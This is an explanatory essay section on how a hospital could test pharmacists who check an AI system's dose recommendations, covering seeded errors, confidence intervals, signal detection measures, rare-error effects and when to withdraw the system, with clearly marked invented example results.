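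### Testing a supervisor

A test should measure more than the share of wrong recommendations she catches, because someone who rejects everything would catch them all. Here are five measures with invented results for the pharmacist and, in the case of projections, the bed manager:

| What to measure | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | Seed errors among ordinary cases | 18 of 20 |
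| Right recommendations left alone | Include cases that experts have confirmed | 72 of 80 |
| Time to intervene | Time from the first available sign until the action takes effect | 14 of the 18 catches came before the dose left the pharmacy |
| Accuracy of projections | Pause a simulation, hide the screens and ask what will happen in the next hour | She expects 12 patients waiting, and the simulation reaches 23 |
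| Stated reasons against observed influence | Vary the recommendation at random and compare choices with explanations | The recommendation shifts choices by 40 points, and 10% of people mention it |

#### What 18 out of 20 proves

Catching 18 of 20 seeded errors gives a detection rate of 90%, but luck plays a large part in so short a test. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true rates that fit the result. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

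[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

(0.9 + 0.096 ± 0.163) ÷ 1.192 = 0.70 to 0.97

A pharmacist who catches 18 of 20 wrong doses in a test scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from 70% to 97%. At 70% she would miss nine of every 30 wrong doses she checked, and at 97% about one. About one in five pharmacists with a true rate of 80% would also score 18 or better. Even a perfect 20 is compatible with a true rate of 84%. If she caught 90 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 83% and 94%.

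The total can also hide a weakness. Perhaps she caught all 15 errors about unusual patients but only three of the five that came from old records. Three out of five is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 23% to 88%, so the hospital needs to test her on many more errors of that kind before it can tell whether she tends to miss them.

#### Catching more or rejecting more

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use signal detection theory for tasks in which a person checks an AI's work. Its main measure, d′, puts a number on sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones:

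d′ = z(share of wrong ones caught) − z(share of right ones overridden)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The pharmacist caught 90% of the wrong doses and overrode 10% of the right ones, so her d′ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. Suppose that after a lecture on automation bias she catches 95% and overrides 18%. Her d′ is still 1.64 + 0.92 = 2.56, so only her threshold for rejecting a dose has changed.

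#### Time, projections and reasons

A late catch should count as a miss. If four of her 18 catches came after the dose had left the pharmacy, she stopped 14 of 20 in time, or 70%, and the interval runs from 48% to 85%.

Mica Endsley developed a method of measuring pilots' situation awareness by pausing a simulation and questioning them about it, and the method is now established. The best questions for supervisors are ones whose answers depend on decisions that have not yet taken effect, since supervisors can answer the others by remembering the screen.

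To check whether pharmacists' written reasons reveal the system's influence on their choices, the hospital could adapt Anthropic's trial with analysts. It would give 40 pharmacists the same simulated patient, for whom two doses are defensible, and ask them to choose a dose and explain why. The system would recommend the lower dose to half of them and the higher dose to the rest. If 16 of the first 20 choose the lower dose and only eight of the second 20 do, the recommendation has moved choices by 40 percentage points. If only four of the 40 mention the recommendation in their reasons, the hospital cannot use written reasons to detect overreliance. This test belongs in a simulation, and its results describe the group better than any one pharmacist.

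A team test should start with a fact that only one junior member knows, such as the patient's correct weight, which a nurse has just measured. The team passes if the correction reaches someone who can stop the dose before the patient receives it. If it doesn't, the observers record how far it got.

#### Seeding errors in live work

Airport software already adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, and tells screeners that a weapon was fictitious as soon as they respond. A hospital that planted dosing errors in the same way would need a separate block to stop them from reaching patients, and should test the block before planting any. Staff should know that errors will be planted, but not when. Bainbridge worried that artificial failures destroy trust. Telling the pharmacist immediately which errors were planted answers this worry, because the pharmacist can then ignore them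 when judging the system.

### Why drills overstate ability

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Experts have the same problem. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported slipping mammograms with known cancers into the normal workload of a screening clinic, where the radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a test session in which half the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%. A clinic that relied on the test session would have expected fewer than half the misses it got.

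A drill with 20 errors in 100 cases has this fault, and participants also know they are being watched. The remedy is to seed errors rarely, over weeks of ordinary work. But at one seeded error per 100 checks, a pharmacist who does 80 checks a shift needs 25 shifts to encounter 20 errors and 125 to encounter 100. Ten pharmacists together would encounter 100 in under three weeks.

The hospital can use live seeding to judge how well the whole arrangement works, and simulations to find individuals who need help. If the group catches 90% of errors in simulations but 70% in live work, the hospital should plan on 70%. Short bursts of practice in which errors are common and feedback is immediate may narrow the gap. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that such bursts helped people find rare targets afterwards.

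### Assessments published in 2026

In autumn 2026, two groups published tests of how well people judge AI advice. Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026), in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, tested 780 employed adults in Türkiye on 24 workplace scenarios, each with an AI recommendation. The test scores people on spotting errors, combining evidence and changing their reliance to suit the advice.

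Scores correlated at 0.41 with a separate measure of decision quality. They accounted for a further 10% of the variation in that measure after the researchers allowed for reasoning ability, experience with AI and other factors. People's own descriptions of their attitudes and skills with AI were generally less closely related to their scores.

That is a decent start, but the study took both measures at about the same time, so it does not show that the test predicts later performance at work. The expected links with time pressure, interruptions and resistance to confident but wrong advice did not appear, and these matter most for a supervisor during a surge. Mizrak and colleagues want the findings replicated before anyone uses the test for consequential decisions.

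Peh and colleagues deal with a different problem. When candidates may use a live AI, they can paste in the question and hand back the answer. The chance that this works is the question's "AI floor", c. If F is the chance that a candidate can do the human part of the task, the chance of success is

P = c + (1 − c)F

and the question gives only 1 − c/P as much information about the person as it would with a floor of zero. Take a candidate with F = 0.5. If the AI alone passes 60% of the time, P is 0.8 and the question gives a quarter of the information, so the test needs four times as many such questions. If the AI alone passes 5% of the time, the question keeps about 90%.

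Peh and colleagues' own test, the SIAA Standard, screens each question against the AI before use. It also checks what candidates understand with the AI switched off, and a serious failure caps the score, so good work elsewhere cannot make up for it. In grading trials, one in 155 simulated candidates who simply copied the AI reached the passing standard. This suggests that the test keeps out copiers, but Peh and colleagues have not yet shown that people who pass do better work.

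Neither test puts people under acute stress or makes errors as rare as they are in practice. An organisation could use the tests to find topics for training, but it would learn more about who should hold final authority over drug doses from seeded errors in its own system.

### Acting on the results

The hospital should set its standard before the test so that it isn't tempted to lower the standard afterwards. Suppose the system gets 5% of doses wrong and the hospital will accept 1% wrong after the pharmacists' check. The pharmacists must then catch at least 1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 80% of the errors. Catching 90 out of 100 meets the standard, because the whole uncertainty interval lies above 80%. Catching 60 out of 100 fails, because the interval is 50% to 69%. Catching 18 out of 20 is inconclusive, because the interval includes 80%, and the hospital should go on testing.

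What to do about a failure depends on who fails and when:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A few people miss errors that their colleagues catch in the same conditions | Retrain those people on that kind of error |
| People do well in calm drills and badly under stress | Retrain with graded stress, and look for tasks to take away during surges |
| Accuracy without AI is falling | Retrain, with regular unassisted cases and feedback |
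| Nearly everyone misses the same kind of error | Redesign, because the screen probably lacks the fact they need |
| People notice errors but act too late | Redesign the deadline, the pause button or the route to the person in charge |
| Detection falls as the queue grows | Redesign the workload |

Whatever the scores, the hospital should stop the system after failures such as a broken pause button or a call that nobody with authority answers. It should restart the system only once it has fixed the problem.

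The hospital should withdraw the system from a task if trained staff in a redesigned job still cannot supervise it well enough and the system's error rate is too high for it to work alone. The hospital should do the same if it cannot measure either staff performance or the system's error rate, because it then has no reason to think that the staff's checks work. It can withdraw the system for only one kind of case, such as patients whose weight was last recorded more than a month ago.

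Withdrawing a system is safe only if people can do the work without it. If a hospital's pharmacists are out of practice at setting doses, the hospital would be replacing a system that errs in 5% of cases with staff whose error rate it does not know. It therefore needs to measure the pharmacists' error rate on the one dose in ten that they set unaided, before it has to switch the system off.
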